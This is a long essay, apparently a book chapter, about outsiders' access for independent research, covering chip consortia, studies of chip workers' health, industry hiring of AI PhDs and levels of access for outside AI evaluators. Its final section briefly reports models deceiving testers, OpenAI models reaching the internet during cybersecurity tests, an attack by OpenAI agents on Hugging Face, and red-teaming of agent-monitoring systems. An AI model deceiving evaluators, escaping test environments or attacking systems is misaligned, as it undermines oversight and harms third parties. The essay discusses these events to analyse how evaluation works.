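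Suppose four of every 100 posts in Facebook's normal feed come from untrustworthy sources, compared with three under the emergency changes and five in the newest-first feed. An experiment run while the emergency changes were in place would find that switching to the newest-first feed increases such posts by two-thirds, but the increase from the normal feed would be only a quarter. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm protects people from misinformation much more than it usually does.

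The original researchers replied that their paper already said a different algorithm might have produced different results. Meta had also announced some of its emergency measures in 2020. The critics questioned whether the results apply to Facebook at other times, which is what most readers wanted to know. They did not show that the experiment was wrong about the weeks it covered, since the researchers had assigned users to the two feeds at random.

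Random assignment can't protect an experiment when the owner changes what the comparison group receives. Bagchi and colleagues had to work out the effect of Meta's emergency changes to its algorithm after the papers were published. The original researchers could have analysed the weeks before and after each change separately if they had had a dated list of every change, but only Meta could have supplied a complete one. AI companies could create the same difficulty by changing a model while outside evaluators are testing it.

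## Shared facilities and worker health in semiconductors

Chip companies control access to their factories at least as tightly as DuPont controlled access to its mice. Universities have still kept doing research on chips and training engineers, largely because governments and companies set up shared facilities and research programmes, most of them in the 1980s. These were much less help to people trying to find out whether making chips harmed the workers.

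### Why universities fell behind

Each generation of chips has smaller parts than the last, and making them takes cleaner rooms and more expensive machines. A leading factory now costs more than $10 billion. Even a research facility for a single stage of production can be too expensive for a university. *Semiconductors* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes an $825 million award for a centre devoted to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest patterns on chips.

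Secrecy is the other obstacle. Manufacturers don't publish their recipes, which can run to hundreds of steps. A designer needs a design kit, a set of files that specify how small and close together the parts can be and how the transistors will behave. Manufacturers usually release these files only to people who sign a confidentiality agreement. An academic who signs can publish a circuit's performance but usually not its complete layout, which would reveal details of the manufacturer's process. Another university that wants to make the same chip has to sign its own agreement first.

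### MOSIS

According to the Good Science Project's history, having a chip made in the late 1970s was extremely expensive, and DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted computing researchers to get chips faster and more cheaply. In 1981 DARPA paid the University of Southern California to start a service called MOSIS. Researchers sent their designs over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. MOSIS combined many designs on one wafer, the disc of silicon that manufacturers cut into chips. It then had a commercial factory make the wafer and returned the packaged chips to the researchers.

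According to the electronics site All About Circuits, customers paid only for the area they used, on a job that would otherwise have cost tens of thousands of dollars. If 40 groups split a $60,000 production run equally, each would pay $1,500.

MOSIS made chips for 12,201 projects in the 1980s, according to a DARPA report cited in *MOSIS in the 1980s* (2025). The total later passed 60,000 designs, according to USC Viterbi's *The MOSIS Service of ISI and SkyWater Collaborate on Silicon IC Design* (2022). From 1985, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) also paid for chips that students designed in their courses. USC Viterbi's *MOSIS Free-Chips-for-Students Program Nears Quarter Century Mark* (2005) reports that this funding ended in 1996, but MOSIS kept the chips free for students. One professor at the University of Tennessee had nearly 200 student chips made this way.

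MOSIS could afford this because it had paying customers. At its peak it filled about 3,000 orders a year and took in up to $10 million, according to USC Viterbi's *The vision of MOSIS 2.0*. Customers could choose what to design without approval from a committee of companies, but they couldn't change how the factory made the chips. MOSIS therefore helped circuit research a lot but did very little for manufacturing research.

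### The consortia and the roadmap

Manufacturing research needed companies' help. In 1982 the American industry's trade association founded the Semiconductor Research Corporation (SRC), a nonprofit that funds university research with money from member companies. Pooling money this way partly solves the underinvestment problem that Arrow described. Suppose a project costs $10 million and would be worth $3 million to each of ten companies. None would pay for it alone, but all gain if each pays $1 million and they share the results.

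*Semiconductor Research Corporation*, by Logar, Diaz Anadon and Narayanamurti, attributes SRC's success to paying close attention to its members' needs. SRC funds "precompetitive" research, which is useful to the whole industry but still some way from a product, and has trained thousands of graduate students for jobs at member companies. Kris Yotam's wiki entry, also titled *Semiconductor Research Corporation*, puts the total at over 15,000 students, including undergraduates, and says SRC has contracts with more than 100 universities. Academics funded by SRC can generally publish their findings.

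However, members have little reason to pay for work that may not be useful for decades. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found that industry was less willing to fund basic research, even though much current technology depends on discoveries made 30 or 40 years earlier.

SEMATECH, which 14 American chip makers formed in 1987 to compete with Japan, concentrated on manufacturing methods and equipment. The Defense Department contributed about $100 million a year until 1996, and the companies matched it. Universities had a much smaller part in SEMATECH than in the Semiconductor Research Corporation.

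Universities also benefited from the industry's shared technology roadmap, a public document that forecast how small chip parts would become and by what date, and listed the problems nobody yet knew how to solve. The National Science and Technology Medals Foundation's *Semiconductor Research Corporation* credits SRC with creating the method behind it. Without seeing any company's manufacturing recipes, a professor could use the roadmap to pick a problem that would matter to industry in ten years.

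The Flemish government founded imec in Leuven, Belgium, in 1984. Companies pay to join its research programmes, and their engineers work in its clean rooms alongside imec's staff and doctoral students. Academics there can therefore use equipment that no university could buy, though mostly on questions that companies will fund.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who chooses the projects | Who may publish |
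|---|---|---|---|
| MOSIS | Customers; DARPA and NSF paid for student chips from 1985 to 1996 | Each designer | The designer, apart from the factory's confidential files |
| SRC | Member companies and government agencies | Mainly the members | University researchers, in general |
| SEMATECH | Member companies, and the Defense Department until 1996 | The members | Detailed results went to members first |
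| imec | Partner companies and the Flemish government | imec and its partners | imec's researchers, apart from partners' confidential results |
| Open design kits | Whoever orders the chip | Each designer | Anyone, including the full layout |

Open design kits are the newest of these arrangements. In 2020 Google and SkyWater, an American manufacturer, released a kit for a process that had been state of the art about twenty years earlier. Anyone can download the files, publish a complete design, and check or change someone else's. SkyWater risked little, because the kit doesn't explain how to run the factory and rivals had long since moved to newer processes. But results from an old process may not hold for the newest chips, so open kits are better for teaching and for testing new circuits than for checking a leading company's claims.

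### The cancelled national centre

In 2022 Congress provided $11 billion for chip research, including a National Semiconductor Technology Center where companies and universities could share advanced equipment. The Commerce Department awarded $7.4 billion to a new nonprofit, Natcast, to run it. About 200 companies and academic institutions joined. On 14 July 2025 Natcast celebrated the opening of an extreme ultraviolet centre in Albany, New York.

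The next month the Commerce Department cancelled the whole award. It argued that the previous administration had broken the law by creating a corporation to do government work without permission from Congress. The Justice Department had earlier advised that Natcast was legal, then reversed that advice. Natcast laid off all its staff and closed in September. In December the department also ended a $285 million award to SRC for an institute on computer models of chip production, and SRC laid off more than two-thirds of its employees.

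In April 2026 the department published a new charter under which it would run the centre itself. A month later its officials had not yet approached the Defense Department, the Energy Department or the NSF, all of which the law requires it to involve. GAO found that the change had meant losing at least two years of planning and spending $64.1 million on closing expenses. It recommended a detailed plan, and the department agreed. By then the department had spent only about 5% of the $11 billion, mostly on research at its own laboratories. It had also promised $900 million of the money to three companies in return for shares in them. Those investments may produce good technology, but they don't give universities a laboratory to use.

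MOSIS survived the end of its federal funding for student chips because its customers already covered most of its costs. Natcast had no such income, and membership fees could hardly have replaced $7.4 billion. Any public facility this expensive, including public computing for AI research, will probably depend on continued political support.

### Miscarriages among chip workers

These arrangements preserved technical research and training, but they gave researchers no way to study chip workers' health. A student could order a chip from MOSIS without learning what the people who made it were breathing, and SRC's members had no obvious reason to fund research that might lead to lawsuits. Research on harm to workers depended instead on companies' consent, court orders and public health records.

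The first warning came from a factory in Hudson, Massachusetts, owned by the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation. James Stewart, a graduate student who worked for the company as a safety officer, told the epidemiologist Harris Pastides about a number of miscarriages at the factory, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists. Production workers wore suits that kept dust off the chips but did not protect the workers from chemicals. The company decided in 1984 to commission a study and released the results in December 1986.

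In a study of Digital's workers, women in photolithography, which prints the circuit patterns, had 31.3 miscarriages per 100 pregnancies, and those in diffusion, which alters the silicon's electrical properties, had 38.9. The rate among unexposed women was 17.8 (Bailar and LaDou, 2009). The study covered only 34 pregnancies among production workers. The rates imply that 12 ended in miscarriage, about six more than expected at the unexposed women's rate. That excess could easily be partly due to chance, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Digital's worker-health study* adds that nobody had confirmed the miscarriages medically.

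The Semiconductor Industry Association then paid for a much larger study. It cost $3.8 million, and UC Davis researchers designed and ran it independently, according to the university's *Miscarriages Tied to Making Computer Chips*. *Association of Spontaneous Abortion and Other Reproductive Effects With Work* (Schenker, Gold and colleagues, 1995) describes the study's two main parts. In one, the researchers interviewed women from 14 companies about pregnancies between 1986 and 1989 and checked reported miscarriages against medical records. In the other, about 400 women gave daily urine samples, which revealed even pregnancies that ended before the woman knew she was pregnant. The samples ruled out the possibility that production workers only remembered or reported more miscarriages.

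IBM paid for a similar study by Johns Hopkins University at two of its factories. All the studies pointed the same way.

| Study | Pregnancies | Risk for production workers compared with others (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Equipment, interviews | 34 among production workers | 1.98 |
| Industry association, interviews | 891 | 1.43 (0.95–2.09) |
| Industry association, urine tests | 53 | 1.25 (0.63–1.76) |
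| IBM, interviews | 1,174 | 1.4 (0.9–1.9) |
| IBM, women followed over time | 92 | 1.3 (0.9–2.0) |

The IBM figures are odds ratios, which exaggerate differences in risk when an outcome is common. Chance could explain any one of the last four results, since each interval includes 1. The evidence about particular chemicals is more convincing. In the industry association's interviews, the risk of miscarriage rose with exposure to the solvents in photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in photolithography, and was about twice as high in the most exposed groups. Production workers who handled neither these solvents nor a fluoride etching mixture had almost the same risk as women outside production (0.98). IBM's study also found that the risk rose with exposure to ethylene-based glycol ethers, the main solvents in photoresist. Schenker and colleagues concluded that the solvents probably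 caused miscarriages. The evidence against fluoride was weaker, because the urine study didn't confirm the link.

The university announced that production workers' odds of becoming pregnant were about 50% lower. But in the journal article, the estimates that accounted for other differences between the women showed reductions of 32% to 44%, and none was statistically significant.

The researchers reported a harm even though the industry funded them. But they needed companies to let them into the factories and identify employees, and the participating companies employed only about a fifth of American chip workers. Companies that refused may have had worse conditions. The Digital Equipment result had also put the industry under pressure to respond, so its cooperation is weak evidence that it would have looked for an unknown risk voluntarily.

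### IBM's mortality records

Cancer is harder to study because it can take decades to develop. IBM kept a file of deaths among employees who had worked there for at least five years and whose families had claimed death benefits. When two former employees in California sued the company over their illnesses, their lawyers obtained the file through a court order. The lawyers asked Richard Clapp, an epidemiologist at Boston University, to analyse it, and he did so with another epidemiologist, Rebecca Johnson.

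The file contained only people who had died, so it couldn't be used to calculate death rates. Clapp (2006), in *Mortality among US employees of a large computer manufacturing company*, instead compared causes of death, using a proportional mortality ratio:

ratio = 100 × (workers' deaths from a cause ÷ expected deaths from that cause)

The expected number of deaths from a cause is the workers' total deaths multiplied by that cause's share of deaths among Americans of the same age and sex in the same period. Of the 27,272 men who had died, 7,697 died of cancer, compared with 7,206 expected, a ratio of 107. The ratio for the 4,669 women who had died was 115. Clapp then repeated the calculation using only cancer deaths, to see which cancers were unusually common.

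| Cancer | Ratio for all male employees | Ratio for men who had worked in manufacturing (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreas | 119 | 126 (101–157) |
| Kidney | 136 | 162 (124–212) |
| Melanoma | 160 | 179 (131–244) |
| Brain and nervous system | 162 | 166 (129–213) |

If factory chemicals were the main cause, the ratios should be clearly higher in manufacturing. The kidney figures fit this fairly well, but the brain cancer figures hardly differ. The file also didn't record race, and melanoma is much more common among white people.

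The judge excluded the analysis from the trial because it didn't connect any particular chemical to cancer, and in February 2004 the jury found for IBM. Clapp had submitted the paper to the journal *Clinics in Occupational and Environmental Medicine*, but he withdrew it in March after a warning from an IBM lawyer. IBM argued that a court order allowed the data to be used only in the lawsuit. Clapp's lawyer replied that IBM had failed to mark a deposition containing the study as confidential, so the study was already public.

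Clapp resubmitted the paper, and in June the journal's publisher, Elsevier, refused it, saying that the journal published only reviews. The issue's guest editor, Joseph LaDou, said that four reviewers had approved the paper and that Elsevier was giving in to IBM. Elsevier denied this. *Nature* reported that seven of the issue's nine other contributors had agreed to withhold their papers in protest. According to The Scientist's *IBM cancer data published*, a New York judge ruled in March 2006 that the data were not confidential and that their publication would serve the public interest. Another journal, *Environmental Health*, published the paper that October.

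*Study of cancer in IBM employees finally published* (Pearson, 2006) reports that IBM called the method flawed and the data "woefully incomplete". IBM also pointed out that the plaintiffs had paid Clapp as an expert witness. Clapp disclosed this in the paper and stated that the plaintiffs' law firm had no part in designing or approving it. The data were incomplete, with usable job histories for only about a third of the dead employees. But Clapp couldn't ask IBM's staff to explain errors or fill in gaps, so IBM was partly responsible for the weakness it criticised.

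IBM preferred a study it had funded at the University of Alabama at Birmingham. Beall, Bender and colleagues (2005) used IBM's yearly employment records for *Mortality Among Semiconductor and Storage Device-Manufacturing Workers*, so they could count living employees as well as dead ones. Among 126,836 people who had worked at three factories, the overall death rate was 35% lower than in the general population, and the cancer death rate was 22% lower.

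These results conflict less than they seem to. Cancer caused about 33% of the deaths in the IBM-funded study, compared with about 27% expected from general death rates. Clapp's method would give a ratio of about 119 for these workers, even though they were less likely than other people to die of cancer. A proportional ratio can rise simply because workers die less often of heart disease. IBM's objection to the method is therefore strong, at least for cancer as a whole.

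The low death rates don't prove that the factories were safe, though. People who are well enough to hold a job tend to live longer than the general population. Half the workers had also spent less than 2.3 years at the factories, and 91% were still alive when the study ended. Beall and colleagues found 10 deaths from brain and nervous system cancer among maintenance workers at one factory, when about four were expected. They examined 49 groups of workers for many cancers, so a few such results could arise by chance. They called for further research.

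IBM's researchers had the better data because the company chose to give it to them. IBM and the university declined to show a reporter their agreement, so outsiders couldn't check whether it restricted publication. After workers raised concerns at a public meeting, Clapp and Hoffman used the records that the court released to study deaths at an IBM factory in New York state (*Cancer mortality in IBM endicott plant workers, 1969-2001*, 2008).

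Researchers in South Korea, which now makes many of the world's chips, have studied workers without a company's consent or a lawsuit. In *Reproductive Hazards Still Persist in the Microelectronics Industry*, Kim, Kim and Lim (2015) used national health insurance claims from 2008 to 2012 to compare women in microelectronics with bank employees, all working women, and women outside the workforce. They found more miscarriages among the microelectronics workers. But insurance claims don't record which chemicals a woman handled, so researchers still need the company's records to trace the cause of the excess.

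## Training, hiring and what universities can still study

The South Korean study of chip workers required expertise as well as public records. Outsiders who want to check an AI company's claims need expertise too, and AI companies are hiring many of the people who have it.

Critics worry that this hiring will lead to more of the same. As companies hire professors and new PhDs, fewer people are left to teach. The remaining students can't afford the computing power for leading research, so they choose cheaper topics or ones that will get them a company job. Eventually, few people outside the companies would know enough to judge their work. Nur Ahmed, who studied the shift with Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, raised the concern about teaching in MIT Sloan's *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*. Strong evidence shows that companies dominate the most expensive research, but the evidence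 that their hiring is leaving universities without teachers is much weaker.

### Where new AI PhDs go

Companies hired 21% of new AI PhDs in North America in 2004 and nearly 70% in 2020, according to Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI research?* Life-science companies hired roughly 30% to 40% of new PhDs in their fields over the same period. The AI figures come from the Computing Research Association's yearly survey of university departments, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses to continue the series to 2024.

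| Year | New AI PhDs | To industry | To academia | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 154 | 76 | 72 | 49% |
| 2020 | 219 | 153 | 61 | 70% |
| 2022 | 362 | 280 | 79 | 77% |
| 2024 | 442 | 288 | 145 | 65% |

These totals leave out PhDs who were unemployed, self-employed or in some other situation. Including them lowers industry's share in 2024 to about 63%. Stanford HAI's counts show that the number of PhDs going to industry has been flat since 2022 and that industry's share has fallen, though Stanford HAI describes the share as flat. Of the 80 additional PhDs in 2024, 66 went to academia.

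More than half of the rise from 21% to 70% had happened by 2010, two years before Hinton's students won the image-recognition contest, so the recent AI boom can't explain all of it. NCSES, the US government's agency for science statistics, reports that among new doctorate recipients who took jobs other than postdocs, the share going to industry rose in every broad field of science and engineering over the past 20 years.

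The number of new AI PhDs who stayed in academia fell only slightly between 2010 and 2020, then more than doubled by 2024. Companies gained new PhDs mainly because universities trained more of them. Some of those who stayed in academia may hold temporary posts and join companies later, but these figures are not evidence that universities are running out of young AI researchers.

The shift back toward academia may already have ended. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* covers all computing PhDs and follows 63 departments and schools that report every year. Industry's share of their American graduates fell from 63.1% in 2022 to 54.8% in 2024, then rose to 61.4% in 2025. Changes of this size are uncertain, because universities didn't know what had happened to 578 of the 2,093 American PhDs in the full 2025 survey. On average, 73% of American institutions respond, according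 to the National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025).

New enrolment in computer science doctorates at the 63 departments fell by 15% in 2025, even though they awarded a record number of doctorates that year. In its *Taulbee Survey 2025*, the Computing Research Association expects the decline to reduce the number of new PhDs, and the pool of candidates for academic jobs, in the early 2030s.

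Company salaries don't seem to have put people off applying for computing doctorates. Between 2022 and 2025, international applications rose from 15,469 to 29,071, and domestic ones from 4,444 to 6,419. One person can apply to many universities, so the number of applicants probably grew less. Still, a shortage of funded places or trouble getting visas would explain falling enrolment better than a lack of interest.

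### What students lose when professors leave

Companies have also hired established professors. Gofman and Jin (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, searched LinkedIn profiles and found 211 AI professors at North American universities who joined a company or founded one between 2004 and 2018. One did so in 2004 and 40 did in 2018. Of the 211, 141 left their universities completely and 70 kept an academic post. The professors who left in 2018 had received, on average, about 19% of all citations to AI professors at their universities.

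Gofman and Jin asked whether students at the affected universities later founded fewer AI companies. They identified 504 founders who graduated from 84 universities between 2010 and 2018. In simplified form, their model was:

log(1 + founders from university *j* in year *t*) = *a*<sub>j</sub> + *b*<sub>t</sub> + *β* × *D*<sub>jt</sub> + *γ* × *R*<sub>jt</sub>

The first two terms account for universities that always produce many founders and for differences between graduation years. *D* is the average share of the university's AI professors who left each year over the previous six years, and *R* is the rank of its computer science department. For tenured professors, *β* was −2.596, so raising *D* by one standard deviation (0.02) lowers the left side by about 0.05.

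An average university had 0.67 AI founders a year, and this estimate implies about 0.08 fewer, or one fewer every twelve years. Gofman and Jin call this a drop of about 5%, but that percentage applies to the number of founders plus one, because their model adds one to the count. Student-founded companies also raised about 20% ($1.66 million) less early funding when tenured departures four to six years before graduation were one standard deviation higher.

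These results fit the explanation that students learned less. The effect was largest when deep-learning specialists left, and it was larger for graduate students than for undergraduates. The number of start-ups in other areas of information technology did not fall, so a general decline at these universities is unlikely to be the cause. Universities that lost professors also did not attract fewer winners of prestigious PhD fellowships, which is some evidence that the best students had not gone elsewhere.

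The effect came mostly from professors who left four to six years before the students graduated. Gofman and Jin infer that the students who lost most were those who arrived after the professor had left. That makes sense for master's students, but a PhD often takes five or six years, so many doctoral students would already have been enrolled when the professor left, and some may have lost their supervisor.

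Professors also don't leave at random, and the LinkedIn search missed some of them. It covered an average of 71% of AI professors at the four universities Gofman and Jin checked. Companies might have begun recruiting more students from the universities these professors left, which could also explain the results. Gofman and Jin doubt this, because the recruiting would have to increase years after the professors left and mainly at top universities that recruiters already knew.

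The larger problem is that the number of start-ups is a poor measure of whether a field can check its own claims. A graduate who becomes an excellent independent auditor is counted the same as one who learned nothing, because neither founded a company. The published version, Gofman and Jin (2024), reports the same main findings, which don't show how many capable critics the universities lost.

The harm also seems to depend on whether the university can replace the professor. Gofman said in an interview in *AI Brain Drain* that departures had no measurable effect on start-ups when universities replaced the professor with someone with similar credentials. But about a quarter of attempts to hire tenure-track computing faculty failed in 2025, according to the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*. Of the 98 departments with unfilled posts, 46% said the main reason was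 that candidates had turned down their offers, while 21% couldn't find a qualified person.

Most departing faculty in the same survey, however, had retired (39%) or moved to another academic job (38%), and only 7.5% had gone to industry. AI professors may leave for companies more often than other computing faculty, and the survey may miss people who work for a company without giving up their university post. Even so, computing departments in 2025 were losing more teachers to retirement than to industry.

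### How computing costs changed academic research

A university can keep its teachers and still lose the ability to do some kinds of research. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues examined 650 notable AI models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024). Of the models that used the most computing power for their time, academic laboratories produced about 65% in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. Companies working without academic partners produced about 81% in 2022. For one kind of model, the largest from an academically led team used less than 1% of the computing power of the largest from industry.

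This gap persisted in 2025, when more than 90% of notable models came from industry, according to the United Nations University. Academics can't close it with ordinary public computing facilities. Brookings reported that academic demand for AI chips in Canada had grown 25-fold since 2013, and that the national platform could meet only about 20% of it in recent years.

In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed tried to find out which universities were losing ground, using 171,394 papers from 57 computing conferences. They treated the 2012 image-recognition contest as an unexpected event that made AI research more dependent on expensive chips. They then used conferences in other areas of computing to estimate what would have happened at AI conferences without it.

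| Group | Estimated change in papers a year at each AI conference |
|---|---|
| Large technology companies | +44 |
| Universities ranked 1–50 in the world | +40 |
| Universities ranked 201–300 | −14 |
| Universities ranked 301–500 | −5 |

The top universities gained almost as much as the companies, partly by working with them, while lower-ranked universities lost out. The 2012 contest also increased demand for skilled people and large datasets, so computing costs may not account for the whole difference. But if they account for much of it, a student's chance to do leading AI research depends heavily on which university admits them and whether it has a company partner.

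Besiroglu and colleagues looked for a similar pattern across the 25 most common topics in machine learning between 2012 and 2021. Where abstracts mentioned computing terms 10% more often, the share of papers written only by academics fell by 1.73%. In natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, it fell by 2.43%.

The academic-only share also falls when professors write with company colleagues or when companies publish more, so its decline doesn't prove that professors abandoned expensive topics. Universities could also still do many projects. In papers at NeurIPS 2021, a leading AI research conference, teams with company authors reported hardware about five times as powerful as other teams did, but only about 30% of company teams had better equipment than the best-equipped academics.

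The evidence is clearer that academics study what companies release. Google made its language model BERT public in 2018, and anyone could use it without paying to train it. The number of NeurIPS papers that studied or used BERT and its close relatives more than tripled between 2019 and 2021, to 65. This gave universities useful work they could afford, but Google had chosen the model they studied.

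Jobs also influence students' choices. Stanford HAI reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer science at American four-year universities fell by 11% between 2024 and 2025, as entry-level programming jobs became harder to find. The number of master's graduates in AI software fields rose by 82% from 2022 to 2024. The figures cover different degrees and years, so they are only rough evidence that students respond to demand from employers.

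### Papers that companies pay for

Companies can also influence university research by funding it. In *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, Gnewuch and Ruas (2025) examined the funding acknowledgements of 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company money rose from less than 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Public and nonprofit funders remained much more important, supporting about half of the papers from 2018 to 2022.

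Acknowledgements understate companies' role. An employee who writes a paper as part of the job may have no grant to acknowledge, and academics don't always mention free computing time from companies. The Brookings article counts authors' employers instead, and finds company co-authors on 38% of papers at ten leading conferences in 2020, up from 22% in 2000.

Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, against 4% of those with other funding, but that comparison is misleading. They calculated these percentages by dividing each group's h5-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* recent papers each have at least *h* citations) by its number of papers. The index usually grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this calculation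 favours smaller groups, and there were about five times as many papers with other funding as with company funding.

The medians are a fairer comparison, but they don't show that company money made the research better. Companies may pick academics who are already successful, or fund subjects that are already popular. They also release software, such as Meta's PyTorch, that researchers cite because they use it.

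Gnewuch and Ruas warn that company-funded research is becoming insular, with its authors mostly citing each other. The evidence for this is weak. Company-funded papers cited other company-funded papers about two percentage points more than average, but papers with other funding, and papers with none, favoured their own group even more strongly. Company-funded papers also cited work that was about three months newer on average than the work unfunded papers cited (4.79 years old compared with 5.03).

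A sponsor could still have a large effect on which questions academics ask, since citation data cover only papers that were written. The data also end in 2022, before the surge in investment that followed ChatGPT.

### What companies give to universities and get from them

Universities gain a good deal from the AI companies. The prospect of a well-paid job draws students into the field, and Google, Facebook, NVIDIA and Qualcomm have paid for PhD fellowships. Much academic AI research runs on PyTorch and TensorFlow, free software that companies built. Academics can also adapt models whose weights a company has released, or examine their inner workings. Stanford HAI reports that uploads to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, have tripled since 2023.

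Companies need universities too, mostly for their graduates. In *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) studied American listed companies from 1980 to 2015 and separated three things universities produce: papers, trained people and inventions. A promising new technology makes companies and universities expand at the same time, so a simple comparison would be misleading. The researchers therefore used changes in federal research budgets that they could predict from the politics of the congressional committees in charge. Each company depends on certain fields, and each field depends on certain agencies, so a change of committee members can alter the supply of PhDs useful to a company for reasons unrelated to the technology.

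| One standard deviation more of | Company patents | Company papers | Leading scientists employed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhD dissertations close to the company's work | +53% | +22% | +9% |
| University patents close to the company's work | −51% | −33% | −8% |

People trained at universities helped companies invent more and raised their profits, while university papers alone had little effect. University inventions mostly replaced companies' own research or competed with it, perhaps because startups brought the inventions to market. Companies at the technological frontier benefited more from trained people than other companies did, so today's leading AI companies would probably suffer if universities trained fewer researchers.

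These estimates are large and call for caution. The method works only if the committees' politics affect companies solely through public science. The same budgets also pay for papers, students and inventions, so their effects are hard to separate.

Even if companies as a group benefit from university training, each has a reason to hire the teachers. Suppose a professor would train 20 PhDs, two for each of ten companies. A company that hires the professor gets all of the professor's work but loses only two future recruits, while the other nine companies lose 18. Chip makers reduced a similar problem by jointly funding graduate students through the Semiconductor Research Corporation.

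Demand from companies in the German dye industry seems to have strengthened university training, as Murmann argued. AI has partly followed this pattern, with the number of new AI PhDs almost tripling between 2010 and 2024. But a nineteenth-century university could probably afford much of the equipment a dye chemist needed, whereas few universities can now afford to train a leading AI model. There may therefore be many AI students who have little experience with the systems that most need checking.

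### Who trains AI safety researchers

Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that universities should stop trying to match the companies and concentrate on judging the quality of research, checking whether others can reproduce it and acting as a counterweight to private interests. This would suit universities' budgets better and make use of their independence.

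But people learn to judge research partly by doing it. Students who had a chip made through MOSIS learned what goes wrong between a design and a working product. AI students can learn something similar by training small models and altering larger ones that companies have released. This prepares them well for many safety problems, but less well for those that appear only in the most capable models or when thousands of chips run together.

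AI safety researchers also train outside degree programmes. MATS, a nonprofit programme, pairs trainees with experienced mentors, some of whom work at AI companies. Anthropic runs a fellowship in which its researchers supervise projects. Programmes like these can respond to a new problem faster than a university can design a degree, and they introduce trainees to people who know the leading systems well.

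Short fellowships can't easily replace universities, because they work best for people who already know how to program and run experiments. A fellow who hopes for a job at the host company may also avoid embarrassing it, much as the seed scientists worried about losing companies' cooperation. A nonprofit programme reduces this pressure, but some remains if its mentors work at the companies where its trainees want jobs.

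The number of fellows would therefore be a poor measure of independent scrutiny. It would be more useful to record where they work two or five years later, and whether those outside the companies still publish findings the companies dislike. The Computing Research Association's survey can't provide this information, because it follows people who earn doctorates. A fellowship that sends nearly all its graduates to AI companies may make those companies' models safer, but it adds few people who can check them from outside.

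## What outside AI safety researchers can examine today

AI safety researchers outside the companies can examine only what a company releases or agrees to share. For most academics, this means the public versions of frontier models and models that companies let people download. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting a few organisations work inside the companies as embedded evaluators. These evaluators can investigate questions that academics can't, but the companies decide what the evaluators see and can remove evidence from the evaluators' reports.

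### What each level of access can reveal

An outside evaluator needs access to a model, information about it, and time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats these separately because a company can provide plenty of one and little of another. The British government's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests models for signs that they are deceiving their developers, each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

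Testing a model through its public interface reveals almost none of the company's secrets. Researchers can check whether ordinary users can get dangerous instructions from the model, but they can't easily measure what it could do without its safeguards, because a refusal may look much like a lack of ability. Limits on how quickly customers can send requests may also leave researchers with too few responses for reliable statistics. The public is already using the model by the time researchers find a problem.

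A company can avoid that delay by letting evaluators test a model before its release. Evaluators learn more if they can also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Reading it can help them tell whether the model refused a task or couldn't do it.

Evaluators can fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on their own examples. This allows them to test whether someone could train the safeguards away, and to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. But evaluators may also learn how to defeat the company's protections, and criminals could use that knowledge if it leaked.

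Some companies give evaluators a "helpful-only" version of a model, which they have trained not to refuse requests, or switch off the filters that block harmful answers. This is the most direct way to estimate how much the model could help an attacker who got past its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues class it as "black-box" access, because the evaluator still sees only the model's inputs and outputs. That label doesn't reflect the risk that a malicious evaluator could use such a model to plan a cyberattack. OpenAI has also disclosed accidents in which its models reached the public internet during two outside partners' cybersecurity tests, which used reduced safeguards.

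"Grey-box" access adds some of the model's internal data, such as log-probabilities, which record how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. A researcher who can only read its responses needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing that answer at least once. With log-probabilities, the researcher can calculate the answer's probability directly, but only for wordings they think to check. Rivals could use the same data to work out a model's size and parts of its design.

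"White-box" access covers everything inside the model, including its activations, the numbers it computes while working on an answer. With this access, evaluators can attack the model more effectively than with prompts alone and look for signs that it has recognised a test. The worst risk is theft of the weights, which would let a thief run the model without the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest letting evaluators analyse the model through an interface that never gives them a copy of it.

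Evaluators need training records to find out how a model came to misbehave. These include its training data, the results of the company's own tests, and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. An evaluator could check when a model began deceiving its testers and whether the company had accidentally rewarded it for this. These records are among a company's most valuable secrets, because a rival could use them to build a similar model.

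Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught recent incidents such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. The problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator, but the point about timing is hard to dispute. A test just before release can't prevent harm that a model does while the company is still developing it.

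Some safety questions are more about the company than the model, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of an AI agent and how staff respond to a warning. Evaluators can investigate these properly only by working inside the company. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, one of its employees spent three weeks inside Anthropic attacking its systems for monitoring AI agents, and another did the same at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies. The companies might have found these eventually, but the results are good evidence that a few weeks of inside access can be useful.

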